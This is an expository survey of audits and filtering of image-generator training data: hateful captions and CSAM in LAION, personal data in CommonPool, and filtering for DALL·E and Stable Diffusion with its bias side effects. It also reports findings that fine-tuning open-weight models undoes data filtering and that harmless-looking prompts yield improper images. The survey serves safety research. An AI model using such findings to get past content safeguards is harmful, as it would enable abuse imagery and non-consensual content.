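In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched for captions and images that link a person's full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation. They had to read the results because words can have several meanings. "Indian", for example, may describe a region rather than the person. They confirmed 142 examples, many of them from news sites.

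### Hateful captions

A classifier can detect hostile captions that contain no word on an auditor's list. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) used one called pysentimiento to compare LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each of the datasets' 160 files, or 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and counted it if any score exceeded 0.5.

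The rate was 0.298 per cent in LAION-400M and 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15 per cent. The paper's headline figure of nearly 12 per cent is more cautious because it is based on the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M and the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B-en. Across LAION-2B-en, a rate of 0.344 per cent amounts to about 8 million captions.

The dataset's size may not be the cause. For LAION-400M, the developers kept an image-caption pair only if CLIP scored the match at 0.3 or more, and they lowered this limit to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention this change as a possible explanation and also suggest that the developers may have drawn more heavily on poorer parts of the web crawl.

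Because hateful captions are rare, the rates depend heavily on the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 1,000, false alarms would make up about a third of the flagged captions. One caption that it scored at 0.9 for hate is a political headline about spending on illegal immigrants, which only some readers would consider hateful. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate, since the same classifier scored both.

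The audit also found a gap in LAION's own safety scores, which a classifier assigns from the image alone. Among images at or above the recommended cut-off for unsafe content, 6.25 per cent had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24 per cent of the rest. But far more images fall below the cut-off, so at these rates they account for more than half of the hateful captions. The team found captions about sexual violence against women paired with inoffensive pictures, and recommended filtering text and images together.

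### Comparing models trained on each dataset

An audit of the data cannot show whether the extra hateful captions affect a model. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested 14 versions of CLIP, the kind of model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Some were trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en. The test images were portraits of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and in identical grey T-shirts. For each portrait, the model chose the best match from eight labels: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

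The table gives the share of men labelled "criminal" by models trained on the smaller dataset, followed by the share for the larger one:

| Group | ViT-L-14 (largest model) | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12% → 77% | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% |
| Latino men | 2% → 71% | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% |
| White men | 8% → 61% | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% |
| Asian men | 0% → 29% | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% |

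The paper's abstract reports that the "criminal" label became 65 and 69 per cent more likely for Black and Latino men, respectively, in the larger models. These increases are in percentage points and come from one model design, ViT-L-14. In both smaller designs, the label became less common for all four groups of men.

In the largest model, the larger dataset mostly shifted the labels for Black and Latino men from one criminal stereotype to another. The share labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65 points for Black men and 75 for Latino men, while the share labelled "human being" hardly changed for Black men and rose by about 6 points for Latino men.

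Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, wording or models could reverse the result, and that differences in training probably contributed to it. The test is therefore weak evidence that larger datasets make models more racist. Every model in the table gave the "criminal" label to Black men most often, which is stronger evidence of a bias that both datasets share.

### Matching known illegal images

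Auditors can't handle images of child sexual abuse in the same way. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, explained that people may not legally search for such images and must report any they come across. Earlier warnings about LAION had therefore remained anecdotal.

Auditors can use hashes to check a dataset for known abuse images without looking at them. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of these images. An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still works on slightly altered copies. Neither can recognise an image that is not on a list.

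Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used both kinds of hash to search LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He sent links to likely images to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked them, so the Stanford Internet Observatory did not have to download them for this step. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then examined the matches. To find abuse images that were not on any list, Thiel also searched for images similar to confirmed ones and used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

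Thiel examined more than 32 million entries, about half a per cent of the dataset, and validated 1,008 abuse images, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). There were 3,226 suspected images, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

Both figures probably understate what developers trained on. About 30 per cent of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and abuse images are especially likely to disappear from the web. Developers who downloaded the dataset's images before those links died may have received the missing ones. Thiel told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true total was two to five times what he had found.

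### Re-LAION-5B and the models already trained

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, as soon as it learned of the report. If it had published a new version with only the links to abuse images removed, anyone could have compared the two versions to obtain a list of those links. LAION (2024) avoided this by removing tens of millions of other links at the same time.

LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a revised version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, in August 2024. One version leaves out 65 million pairs flagged by both an image classifier and a search for suspicious words in the captions. The other leaves out 176 million, including most of the sexual images. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children.

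Of the removed links, 2,236 matched hashes of known or suspected abuse images, and these include Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, and argues that estimates of many thousands are too high. But LAION matched exact hashes, which miss altered copies. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied about 16 million hashes, and these matched at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 came only from Thiel's list. Without his broader search, LAION would have missed nearly half of the links. Its total is therefore an upper bound only for exact copies of images on the lists.

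Cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that most of the harm came from models rather than datasets. His report recommended that hosts stop distributing any of these Stable Diffusion models that lacked added safety measures.

Runway, which created version 1.5, removed an older Stable Diffusion model from the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the report, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, yjernite, flagged an upload on the site that appeared to be the original LAION data, even though the cleaned version was already available.

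Abuse images have also turned up in data for safety tools. Researchers use NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images, to train nudity detectors. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the collection contained nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims.

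The rate in NudeNet is about one image in 1,000, compared with one link in 2.6 million for the matches in LAION-5B. Part of the difference may be because NudeNet used pornography sites and because the centre also reviewed images by hand. The centre did not search for abuse images it did not already know about.

The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the NudeNet dataset or a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. The website that had distributed the dataset since 2019 no longer offers the identified images, but the classifiers trained on them remain a separate problem, as with Stable Diffusion.

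### Searching for personal data

Personal data is harder to match against a list, because most of it appears only once or twice. Hong and colleagues looked for it in DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its curators had warned that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, and their download script blurs faces by default. In April 2025, the team downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or 12.8 million pairs, to see what it contained and how well the blurring worked.

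Researchers auditing a training dataset used software to read the text inside images and a Microsoft tool, Presidio, to flag names, addresses and numbers that looked like identity or account numbers. Many flags were wrong, including random digits that Presidio mislabelled as bank details, so the researchers checked the flagged items by eye. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, some belonging to children.

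Much of this work has to be done by hand, as their search for résumés shows. Of 3,634 downloaded images with words such as "curriculum vitae", only 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. The team matched 168 of these to a real person, usually through a LinkedIn profile. Since the sample is a thousandth of the dataset, this suggests that CommonPool contains 136,000 to 200,000 such documents. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed documents without the chosen words and people without a public profile. Many of the documents list home addresses, dates of birth or other people's contact details.

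To test CommonPool's face blurring, the auditors ran a second face detector on 100,000 of its images. It detected faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. The auditors checked all of these and confirmed human faces in 854, while the rest were drawings or errors. At that rate, CommonPool contains 100–119 million images with faces that the blurring script leaves visible. Most of these faces are very small, which makes them harder to recognise, and both detectors may have missed others.

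Dead links limited this audit too. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the sample's images failed to download, though all had been available two years earlier. In about a fifth of these cases, the website refused access. Some of those images still opened in an ordinary browser, so the site had probably blocked the download script. The captions, including any names, remained in the dataset.

Hong and colleagues explain that the EU's data protection law covers personal data even when it is public, while California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. CommonPool's host lets people search for their data and ask to have it removed, but they first have to suspect that it is there.

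### Closed datasets and the EU's summaries

Thiel suspects that generators trained on private data have similar problems to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies can check. Developers who publish their data therefore attract criticism that their more secretive competitors avoid. Even with public access, Birhane and colleagues lacked the resources to examine all of LAION-2B-en, which takes 6.2 terabytes to store.

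The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In July 2025, the European Commission released a template for these summaries, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's page for the template describes the aim as a "common minimal baseline". The obligation took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

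In their published training-data summaries, providers state the approximate amount of text, images, audio and video, when they stopped collecting data, and which kinds of source they used. They must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Maynard compiled these summaries into a dataset and found that there is no central register of them (*EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*).

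Early summaries of training data are often poor. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 80 of them and scored their transparency and usefulness. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* describes them as vague, incomplete and hard to find, and notes that the EU's AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied.

Even a complete summary would not replace an audit. An auditor could use a list of websites to find a source of pornography or news photographs, but not to learn which images the developer kept after filtering. An auditor also needs the captions to count how often women appear as mechanics, and hashes of the files to check for known abuse images, but the template requires neither.

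### Datasets built on consent

Some researchers avoid scraping by asking people to take part. The 597 people in the portraits that Birhane and colleagues used consented and were paid. They also chose their own race and gender labels, so software did not have to guess them from appearance. But they had to choose from four racial categories and two genders, so the labels may fit some of them badly.

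Sony's FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), released in November 2025, is larger and more international. It contains about 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 consenting people from some 80 countries and territories, along with their descriptions of themselves. Sony built FHIBE to test computer-vision models for bias. It is far too small to train a general image generator from scratch, since LAION-5B has more than 500,000 times as many images.

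## Filtering training data

If an audit shows that a dataset contains sexual, violent or illegal images, developers can filter the data, which means removing examples before training a model on it. They use classifiers for this, which can miss improper images or wrongly flag proper ones. A filter's recall is the share of improper images it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of proper images it flags. Making a filter stricter usually raises both.

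### OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2

The best-documented filter, now several model generations old, is the one OpenAI built for DALL·E 2, an image generator released in April 2022. It screened a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images for graphic violence and sexual content, and OpenAI published an account of how it worked.

The team wrote a specification for each category and gathered a few hundred images that did and did not belong to it. A classifier trained on so few examples makes many mistakes, so the team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next.

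To reduce false positives, the developers set the classifier to flag almost anything that might be improper, and people labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the classifier learned from its false positives and the labellers saw fewer disturbing images. This method could not find improper images that the classifier had missed, because nobody looked at the unflagged ones.

To find those, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and noted which improper images these versions tended to miss. The team then searched the unlabelled data for similar-looking images, and people labelled these too.

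Finally, OpenAI ran the classifier on the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall. It reasoned that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it more later. The filter removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

OpenAI tested the filter by training two versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, though OpenAI gives no figures for the difference.

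### How the filter changed who appears

Filtering also had a side effect. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost exclusively men.

OpenAI suggests two reasons why filtering removes more pictures of women than of men. The dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of them. The classifier may also have learned to flag women more readily.

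To check this on the whole dataset, the team counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filter had used only the images, so the captions were a separate measure. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14 per cent and that of "man" by 6 per cent.

These averages are too small to explain the "a ceo" result by themselves. The filter kept 86 of every 100 captions with "woman" and 94 of every 100 with "man", so if the two words had been equally common before filtering, women's share would have fallen only from 50 to about 48 per cent. The filter may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others. OpenAI does not report how many images it generated for the prompt, so chance may also have contributed to the result.

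### Restoring the original proportions

OpenAI corrected the shift by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. If the dataset started with 100 of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs would remain. Doubling the training loss for each dog image has the same effect as showing it to the model twice, which restores the balance.

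In a real dataset, developers don't know in advance which kinds of image the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. Every image that survived the filter then received this weight:

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Because the classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from both datasets, Bayes' rule implies that this ratio equals the image's frequency in the unfiltered data divided by its frequency in the filtered data. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered dataset and 1/3 of the filtered one, so each dog gets a weight of 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 and 2/3, so each cat gets a weight of 0.75. The 25 dogs and the 50 cats then have the same total weight, 37.5.

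The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same weight, so the correction would have no effect. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories without reproducing the filter's individual decisions.

OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and its outputs for the prompts that had shown bias became much more like the unfiltered model's. In the weighted captions, "woman" was 1 per cent less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1 per cent more frequent. (OpenAI reverses the two words here, but its earlier figures show the correct order.) Weighting narrowed the gap with the unfiltered data for most, but not all, of the words the team checked.

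Reweighting only restores the skew that existed before filtering. Fewer than half of the chief executives the unfiltered model generated were women, and the weights bring the filtered model back to that point. They can't replace the variety lost with the removed images, because they only make the remaining pictures of women count for more.

### A narrower filter for DALL·E 3

For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for the most serious kinds, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more data for training and reduced the bias against generating women. The system card does not give figures for either effect.

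An early version of DALL·E 3 could still generate sexual content, and it sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts, including one about a picnic in a park. OpenAI relied on later safeguards to catch these images. When prompts did not describe a person, the early version also tended to show people who were White, young and female. A filter that removes fewer images of women therefore does not by itself produce a balanced model, although the new filter may not have caused this tendency, because other parts of the system had also changed.

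### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 much more strictly than for the 1.x versions. It trained the model, released in November 2022, on a subset of LAION-5B from which it had removed sexual images. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as a score of 0.1 from LAION's classifier, which estimates how likely an image is to be unsafe. The filter could therefore remove even images scored by the classifier as probably harmless.

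According to Fortune (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, justified the filter to users by saying that a model able to generate both children and pornography was likely to lead to disaster, so the company had to block one or the other.

The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down" their number, which made people harder to generate. Version 2.1 followed within weeks. Stability AI made it by fine-tuning version 2.0 on data from a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult content but wrongly flagged fewer images.

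Two studies compared these versions with others. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) used more than 4,700 real prompts that are unusually likely to produce inappropriate images. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used 1,334 mostly sexual prompts from several sources. Both teams generated ten images per prompt and classified them automatically.

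| Share of images classed as inappropriate or unsafe | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brack and colleagues, sexual prompts | 29% | 23% | 22% | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, all prompts | 20.9% | not tested | 14.4% | 11.3% |

Between versions 1.5 and 2.1, the rate fell by about a quarter in one test and a third in the other. Brack and colleagues call the filter's effect slight. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) also reports that version 2.0 could still generate nudity.

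Even these reductions may not be entirely due to filtering. Stability AI also replaced the text encoder in version 2.0, which made it harder to generate images of celebrities or imitate particular artists. Wu and colleagues took 400 of their prompts from image collections, choosing prompts whose matching pictures a checker had already flagged. If an early version of Stable Diffusion made those pictures, this selection makes the early versions look worse relative to later ones.

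Unsafe images became rarer, but gender bias increased. Wu and colleagues tested ten occupations and found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed only one gender for two of them, and SDXL for eight. They don't establish a cause, and the increase may be unrelated to the filter.

The difference looks far larger in what users made with the models. For *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where people share modified models and the images they make with them. Three search terms for sexual images returned at least 179,345 results for Stable Diffusion 1.x, at least 300,000 for SDXL and only 128 for Stable Diffusion 2.x. The site had 37,075 modified versions of 1.x with a sexual-content tag, and 186 of 2.x.

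Most of this gap reflects how few people used Stable Diffusion 2 for anything. Among Civitai models based on version 1.x, there were 49 sexual models for every 100 others, compared with 20 for every 100 among those based on 2.x. These ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models based on 1.x and about 930 based on 2.x. The sexual share therefore fell much less than the number of sexual models did. The filter may have contributed to the model's unpopularity, since some users said they had abandoned it because it could not produce sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and users' preferences could explain part of the difference.

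SDXL shows how hard it is to tell from a model's outputs or use whether its training data was filtered. Stability AI did not disclose whether it had filtered SDXL's data for sexual content. Wu and colleagues guessed that it had, because unsafe outputs became rarer, while Kamachee and colleagues concluded that it probably had not, because sexual use of the model rose sharply.

### Training the same model on different data

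A controlled experiment avoids these problems by changing only the data. *No Safe Dose* trained the same image model on several versions of a dataset. The original had 7.94 million AI-generated images, of which a classifier marked 96,000, or 1.2 per cent, as unsafe. One version left out all the unsafe images, and others repeated them to increase their share of the data. The study then tested each model with 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 likely to produce unsafe images.

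| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe outputs from harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs from other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Removing every image the classifier marked reduced unsafe outputs from the second group of prompts by about a fifth. Harmless prompts produced unsafe outputs about 1 per cent of the time, whatever the data contained.

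The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in a dataset of 1 million, 26.2 per cent of all outputs were unsafe, compared with 20.6 per cent for the full dataset of 8 million. When unsafe images made up the original 1.2 per cent of both datasets, the models produced unsafe outputs at similar rates. A developer can therefore expect a similar benefit from removing the same fraction of a larger dataset, at least up to the sizes tested.

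Filtering did not measurably reduce the quality of the images or how well they matched the prompts. OpenAI got a similar result when it removed near-duplicates from DALL·E 2's data to keep the model from copying training images. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset, and people slightly preferred the resulting model. But average quality scores would not reveal a change like the one OpenAI found for "a ceo", so a filter that doesn't lower those scores may still have changed who appears in the images.

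Later training also reduced the benefit of filtering. When the researchers fine-tuned the fully filtered model on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers had all judged safe, its overall rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. They suggest that the model became better at producing realistic images of every kind, including unsafe ones. Models that had seen unsafe images also became less safe after fine-tuning, and still produced unsafe outputs more often than the filtered model.

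### Why removing the forbidden images may not be enough

The most important result in *No Safe Dose* may be how often models still produced unsafe outputs after their training data was filtered. The classifier may have missed some unsafe images, so the researchers built a stricter dataset, keeping an image only if four different classifiers all labelled it safe. The overall rate of unsafe outputs fell only from 16.6 to 13.6 per cent. When the training data consisted of filtered real photographs from the web instead of AI-generated pictures, the rate was 23.1 per cent.

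The researchers attribute most of the remainder to the model's ability to combine things it learned from separate, harmless images, such as by putting a harmless object in a harmless scene to make a threatening picture. Part of the remainder also depended on the text encoder. When the researchers used one that its developers had trained to suppress unsafe meanings, the rate fell to 9.6 per cent.

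This also helps explain why filtering worked better for some categories than others. The share of nudity and sexual content in the outputs closely tracked the share of unsafe training data, while hate and self-harm had no clear relationship to it. A model needs images of nudity in its training data to learn to generate it. Humiliation depends more on how the people and objects in a picture are arranged, and each of them may be harmless on its own.

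Developers need to remove known child sexual abuse images, such as those found in LAION, from training data because a model can learn to reproduce them. But a model trained on both pictures of children and adult pornography might combine the two, even if its data contained no abuse images. To prevent this, a filter has to remove at least one of those two kinds of images.

Developers have filtered training data in different ways. OpenAI removed people from the data for the public version of GLIDE, which prevents the model from combining children with sexual content but also leaves it unable to draw people. Stability AI removed sexual content from the data for Stable Diffusion 2. A third option is to remove children and keep adult sexual content.

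### Removing images of children

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this last option in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They filtered out children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", the other element of the American legal definition.

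One study compared more than 20 automatic ways to detect children, using the images, the captions or both. On a labelled sample of about 10,000 pictures of people, the best method found 93.9 per cent of those that showed a child. It combined a vision-language model with a search for 556 words and phrases related to children.

The method's false-positive rate was 35 per cent. The sample had 1,675 images with children and 8,262 without, so the method correctly flagged about 1,570 images and wrongly flagged about 2,890. Some errors came from matching parts of words. For example, searching for "brat" flags every caption that contains "celebration".

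If 7 per cent of the images in a web dataset of 2 billion show children, a filter with 93.9 per cent recall would miss about 8.5 million of them. On a second dataset of web images with faces, the most accurate method would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400 in fees. The team used a cheaper method, which found 87.3 per cent of the children and left more than 500,000 images of them.

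The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. They could not legally or ethically test whether the models would produce abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Like abuse images, it combines a child with something else, and filtering left glasses in the training data. Study participants judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses.

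To measure difficulty, they estimated how many images someone would have to generate for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, this is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Filtering made the substitute harder to produce, but n was never more than 12, at which more than one attempt in five succeeds. The children also looked several years older than those from the unfiltered models. In a summary for the research centre CISPA, Koltermann (2026) writes that filtering adds up to about ten attempts. The researchers conclude that filtering gives a closed model limited protection.

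One study found that filtering training data gives an open-weight model no protection, because anyone who has the parameters can train the model further and restore most of what the filter removed. Better detection would not solve this. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers used an older version of Stable Diffusion and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The original model could not draw the character, but it could after further training.

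A child with glasses is a much simpler subject than the one the researchers care about, and they acknowledge that a model's ability to produce one may not predict its ability to produce the other. Their models were also small by commercial standards, and they expect filtering to be weaker with larger datasets because more images of children would get through. They did not test a dataset with neither children nor sexual content, or a filter combined with the other safeguards that closed models usually have.

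The filter also affected subjects that nobody had meant to remove. The model trained on face images became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in its data showed children. The other model did not become worse at this, since more than half of the images in its dataset show no people, which probably left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

Both filtered models generated older-looking women for "mother". Koltermann adds that the babies disappeared from these pictures. One of the models also generated more paintings and other stylised images for "mother" and "woman". A standard measure of image quality showed few significant changes, so a developer who relied on it would probably have missed these effects.

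The team also tried filters with fewer false positives. These fixed some of the problems on the dataset of faces but caused new ones on the other dataset, where playgrounds became harder to generate. Creţu and colleagues expect that larger datasets would make related subjects easier to generate again, but that filtering would still change how those subjects look. For example, a filter that removes most pictures of young mothers leaves mostly pictures of older mothers, however many images remain.

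### The case for filtering

Creţu and colleagues tested a recommendation to keep images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. It is one of the measures in Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-safety organisation wrote with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Thorn lists 11 companies that have committed to its principles, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Meta (2024) said that keeping abuse material out of training data is essential to preventing models from producing more of it.

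One argument for filtering is that it is harder to undo than most other safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off a separate safety classifier, but they would need suitable images, computing power and some skill to teach the model what it never learned. They see filtering as harm reduction, since a barrier that stops only some people is still useful. They also reject the argument that filtering the data for new models is pointless while unfiltered models remain available.

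Creţu and colleagues doubt that small barriers will deter people who seek abuse images, because these people are highly motivated and already willing to break the law. The two positions are compatible if filtering mainly stops casual misuse. But people share modified models, so one skilled person can remove the barrier for many others. Kamachee and colleagues therefore also want the sites that distribute models to take down those made for abuse.

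Another objection to filtering, from Brack and colleagues, is that a model can avoid inappropriate content more reliably if it has learned what that content looks like, because developers can then steer it away during generation. They add that definitions of inappropriate content vary between settings and change over time, and that retraining a model for each one would be impractical. This argument is strongest for closed models, where the provider controls the steering. It does not justify keeping child abuse images in a dataset, because they harm the children in them regardless of what a model learns.

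Outsiders have little evidence of what companies do. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) let companies meet their transparency commitments with reports they had already published. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies support the recommendations in public without disclosing which measures they use or how well these work.

Kamachee and colleagues looked into ten popular open-weight video models and found that only two developers had mentioned filtering sexual content from their training data. One did so in a brief email, and the other, Alibaba, wrote a single sentence about filtering the data for its Wan models. Yet Wan accounted for 62 per cent of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of the site. Alibaba did not reply to a request for details, so the researchers could not tell how strict its filter was.

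## What users ask for and how often models produce improper content

Models trained on filtered data can still produce improper images, so the harm they do depends partly on what people ask for. Researchers have examined logs of real prompts, and have also given models chosen prompts and counted the improper results. The rates they report range from under 1 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, largely because their prompts differed so much.

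### Kinds of improper request

Improper requests include those for sexual, violent or hateful content, deceptive pictures, pictures of real people in invented scenes, and sexual or abusive images of children. Many requests fit several categories. A fake photograph of a politician beating a protester, for example, is violent and deceptive, and it depicts a real person.

Sexual, violent and hateful content is usually visible in the picture itself. Whether a picture is deceptive depends on how someone presents it, and the harm in a sexual picture of an adult often depends on whether that person consented.

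Test sets focus on visible content. Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a widely used set built by Schramowski and colleagues, covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sorts unsafe images into sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political ones. Neither list has a separate class for deception, real people or children, so a system could do well on both tests and still turn a stranger's photograph into a nude image on request.

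### Law, culture and providers' rules

Schramowski and colleagues define inappropriate content broadly, including anything that "might otherwise cause anxiety". An accurate picture of a war could meet this definition. They acknowledge that judgements vary between cultures.

People also agree more about some classes of content than others. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, eight people rated generated images. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.85 for sexual content and violence but 0.61 for hate speech and 0.62 for stereotypes. All eight had a Greek cultural background, so raters from several countries might agree less.

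People also disagree about which political images are improper. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety test for image generators, treats as risky both mockery of political leaders and any clearly identifiable picture of Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin or Joe Biden, including official portraits. Many democracies protect political satire, so a provider that followed these categories would refuse requests that are legal there.

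In the EU, whether a sexual image of an adult is lawful depends on consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new rule, which covers realistic sexual images of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. The same prompt and picture can therefore be lawful in one case and unlawful in another, and the provider may not be able to tell which from the prompt's wording.

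A provider's own rules can be stricter. In 2022, the official Stable Diffusion chat server on Discord banned all sexual and violent images, even those of fictional adults.

### What early users typed

*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022), the largest early collection of real prompts, comes from that server. It contains 1.8 million different prompts and the 14 million images that Stable Diffusion made from them. Users typed their prompts into a public channel, where a bot ran the model and posted the results.

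The researchers searched the prompts for names and found that more than 65,000 images (about 0.5 per cent of the collection) came from prompts that mention Donald Trump and more than 48,000 (about 0.3 per cent) from prompts that mention Joe Biden. Some of these prompts portrayed politicians negatively, such as under arrest. Female celebrities were also common, and some prompts placed them in sexual scenes that the researchers say could amount to non-consensual pornography. A keyword search also found possible misinformation, including a request for an image of scientists putting microchips into a vaccine.

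These counts show that people made such requests from the start, but they do not show what share of all requests was improper, because most prompts that name a politician may be harmless. The team's detector could not determine that share either, because only 36 per cent of the prompts it flagged were improper.

The collection probably understates how much people wanted improper images. The server's rules forbade them, moderators removed some, and a built-in filter blurred others. Everyone could also see what a user had asked for. The users had access before the model's release, and the researchers expect that most were AI art enthusiasts.

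### Prompts that look harmless

Some users openly ask for improper images. Prompts that mention nothing improper can also produce them, either because the user disguised the request or because the model added improper content the user didn't want.

Schramowski and colleagues collected prompts of both kinds for I2P. They searched Lexica, a search engine for Stable Diffusion images, for 26 words and phrases describing inappropriate content, and took the prompts used to generate up to 250 images per search. Lexica matched searches to images rather than prompts, so a prompt could be included without containing any of the search words. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts.

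An automatic tool rated only 1.5 per cent of the prompts in I2P as toxic. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that the banned-word list used by Midjourney, a commercial image generator, would have blocked 34 per cent. The two figures measure different things, since a calm description of a naked body can contain a banned word without being abusive. By either measure, most of the prompts are not openly improper.

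### Output rates for the first models

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, without its safety measures. Two classifiers, one for sexual images and one for inappropriate images in general, flagged 39 per cent of these images.

This figure is probably too high, because the general classifier often flagged harmless images. The researchers estimated the false-positive rate at roughly 9 per cent. If the classifiers missed no improper images, the true figure would be about 33 per cent.

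*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used a different classifier on a subset of I2P and found a much lower rate for the same model:

| Class | Schramowski and colleagues, full set | *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, subset |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 48% |
| Violence | 43% | 27% |
| Shocking | 52% | 26% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 21% |
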